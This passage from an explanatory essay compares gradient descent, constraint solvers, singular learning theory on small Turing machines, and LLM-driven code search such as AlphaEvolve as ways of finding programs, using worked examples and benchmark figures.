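A system can be a kernel machine and still execute an algorithm. The linear unit is exactly a kernel machine, and once trained it gives correct answers for numbers of any length. The infinitely wide networks studied by Back de Luca and colleagues are also kernel machines, and with rounding and a loop, they execute algorithms.

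In most networks, the slopes depend on the weights, so the kernel changes during training. Critics have since pointed out that Domingos's formula describes such a network as a kernel machine only loosely. The kernel in his formula accumulates over the whole of training and each *a*ᵢ depends on *x*, whereas an ordinary kernel machine has a kernel fixed beforehand and uses the same *a*ᵢ for every question. If a network has learned to add by rotation, that method helps determine the kernel. Calling the network a kernel machine does not explain how it came to treat certain inputs as similar.

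### Making programs continuous

Researchers have also tried to apply gradient descent to programs themselves. Gradient descent relies on small changes having small effects, but Murfet quotes a warning from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra that changing a single bit of a program can have drastic effects. The usual solution is to replace each choice in the program with probabilities. Suppose an unknown logic gate is OR with probability *m* and AND with probability 1 − *m*. For the inputs 1 and 0, OR gives 1 and AND gives 0, so the expected output is *m*. Training can raise *m* gradually, and at *m* = 1 the gate is an ordinary OR.

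In *TerpreT*, Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues (2016) compared this approach with older ones on the same problems. TerpreT is a language for describing a machine while leaving its program blank. A computer can then fill it in by gradient descent, integer linear programming, or one of two constraint solvers, Z3 and Sketch, which rule out combinations by logical reasoning. The comparison covered 12 tasks for four kinds of machine, and most tasks had only five examples. One task was the full adder, where the computer had to connect logic gates to reproduce the eight rows of the carry rule.

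| Method | Tasks solved, out of 12 | Time to find a full adder |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 6, counting any task solved in at least one run | Not found in 2,400 runs |
| Integer linear programming | 8 | 38 seconds |
| Z3 | 8 | 1.9 seconds |
| Sketch | 12 | 3.5 seconds |

With five times as much training, gradient descent found a full adder in 3 of 2,400 runs. Gaunt and colleagues explain such failures with a simpler puzzle. Some bits form a ring, the first bit is 0, and every pair of neighbours must be equal, so all the bits must be 0. With probabilities in place of bits, gradient descent can get stuck on a ring of eight at

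0, 0, ½, 1, 1, 1, ½, 0,

where each number is the probability that the bit is 1. Lowering one of the halves improves its match with the 0 on one side and worsens its match with the 1 on the other by the same amount. Changing a 1 beside it does not help either, because a bit with an even chance of being 0 or 1 matches both equally well. Every slope is zero, although the solution is wrong. Rounding the halves does not help, since a 0 still ends up beside a 1 in two places. To reach the right answer, all three 1s would have to change together.

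The number of these dead ends grows exponentially with the size of the ring. Basic gradient descent always solved rings of four bits, solved rings of eight in 53 per cent of runs and rings of 16 in 14 per cent, and never solved larger ones. With added noise and tuned settings, it sometimes solved rings of up to 64 bits but never rings of 128. The other methods can solve the puzzle easily.

Gradient descent succeeded more often when it had more gates than it needed. It found a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1, in 36 per cent of runs when it had the minimum of two gates, and in 60 per cent when it had three. Extra gates also helped it find full adders, though they usually slow constraint solvers down. Ordinary networks have far more units than most tasks require, which may partly explain why gradient descent works better on them than on a minimal program.

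None of the four methods could work out from five examples how to merge two sorted lists, even in 40 hours, so the results do not show that constraint solvers can find long programs. Murfet said in 2018 that program induction had succeeded only with short programs, and that the neural approaches had not yet gone much further.

### Turing machines on a smooth landscape

Murfet does not accept Dijkstra's conclusion that programs have no useful notion of a small change. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) and Murfet and Troiani's *Programs as Singularities* (2025) extend the set of Turing machines to a continuous space by allowing each entry in a machine's table to be misread with some probability. A correct machine that never misreads its table is a point in this space where the loss is as low as possible, and the shape of the loss around that point depends on how the machine works. These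 points are called singularities because the loss around them is typically flat in many directions, instead of curving upwards in all of them like a bowl.

Murfet and Troiani analyse a small machine that accepts a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. It starts in the state "reject". On a B it moves right, and on an A it changes to "accept" and stays where it is. Its table has six rows, one for each combination of three symbols (A, B and blank) and two states. Each row has five possible errors (two wrong symbols to write, one wrong state and two wrong moves), so there are 30 in total.

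Let *w* be the probability that the machine reads an A in the state "reject" and fails to change to "accept". The machine runs for two steps on A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB. On BA, it reaches the A only at the second step, so one error is enough to give the wrong answer. On A, AB and AA, it is already on an A at the first step and gets another chance at the second, so one error does no harm. If the strings are equally likely and *H* is the average squared probability of a wrong answer, then

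*H* = *w*²/6 + terms in *w*³ and higher powers.

For 24 of the 30 errors, a single occurrence never changes an answer on these strings, so the *w*² term is zero. For example, it doesn't matter what the machine writes over an A, because the machine never leaves "accept". Dijkstra was right that a single change can ruin a program, but most single changes to this one are harmless on these strings.

This matters for Bayesian learning, which gives every possible program a probability and updates it with the data. Two correct machines fit the data equally well. But if the loss around one of them is flatter, more of the nearby noisy programs also work well, and that region gets more probability. A number λ, the learning coefficient, measures this and is smaller where the loss is flatter. With *n* examples, the flatter region's advantage grows roughly as

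*n*^(λ₂ − λ₁).

A difference of 2 in λ gives a factor of about a million at 1,000 examples. An ordinary bowl in 24 directions has λ = 12, but if the 24 harmless errors are the only ones allowed, λ is at most 6. A Bayesian learner can therefore favour one algorithm over another even when their answers are identical. Two algorithms may not differ in every direction, however. An automatic search found a second machine for the same task that erases the As it reads. For the error described by *w*, the second machine's loss has the same curvature as the first's.

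According to *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, the length of a program's shortest description bounds λ, which links the theory to Solomonoff's preference for short programs. But the two preferences differ, because Murfet and Troiani show that a program that corrects its own errors is flatter, and error correction usually makes a program longer. Something similar might explain why the correct adders that Papazov and colleagues extracted had more states than the faulty one that training avoided, though nobody has tested this.

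The theory also allows a wrong program to be favoured until there are enough examples. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* calls places where a search may get stuck because a flatter loss makes up for a worse fit "siren minima". Suppose a wrong program has an extra loss of 0.01 per example and a λ that is 2 lower than the correct program's. It is favoured as long as 0.01*n* is less than 2 ln *n*, which holds up to about 1,500 examples.

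These results are about Bayesian learning, which considers the whole space of programs, whereas gradient descent follows a single path through it. They also depend on which universal machine runs the programs, how errors enter, and how many steps the machine runs. So far the geometry has been worked out in detail only for tiny Turing machines, which are much simpler than a trained language model.

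### Searches that produce source code

The alternative is to search for code that people can read. François Chollet suggested in 2017 that a discrete search, perhaps one that imitates evolution, could generate source code until a program matched its specification. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, language models propose changes to a program. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for more changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 when Volker Strassen's 1969 method is applied twice.

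Gradient descent trained the language models, but the search moves from one complete program to another, so it cannot end up halfway between two programs as TerpreT's gradient descent did. The search can still stall if none of the proposed changes improves the score. The models learned from code that people wrote, which biases the search towards programs that people might write. Solomonoff's method instead biases its search towards short programs.

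The product is an ordinary program, although by Petricek's comparison constructing it resembles training a network, because people specify what they want and a computer searches for it. People can read and verify the program like any other code. For example, a mathematician can check the method for multiplying matrices by multiplying out its formulas and confirming that they are right for all matrices, without knowing how the language model arrived at them.

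Readable code can be wrong, and a program can pass an evaluator's tests but fail on other inputs. The simulator Claude wrote for MicroPy was ordinary Python, but its rules differed from MicroPy's in several places. Some tasks also seem to have no short program that people could read. A program that recognises dogs in photographs is easy to score with enough labelled pictures, but the best ones found so far still consist mostly of trained weights.
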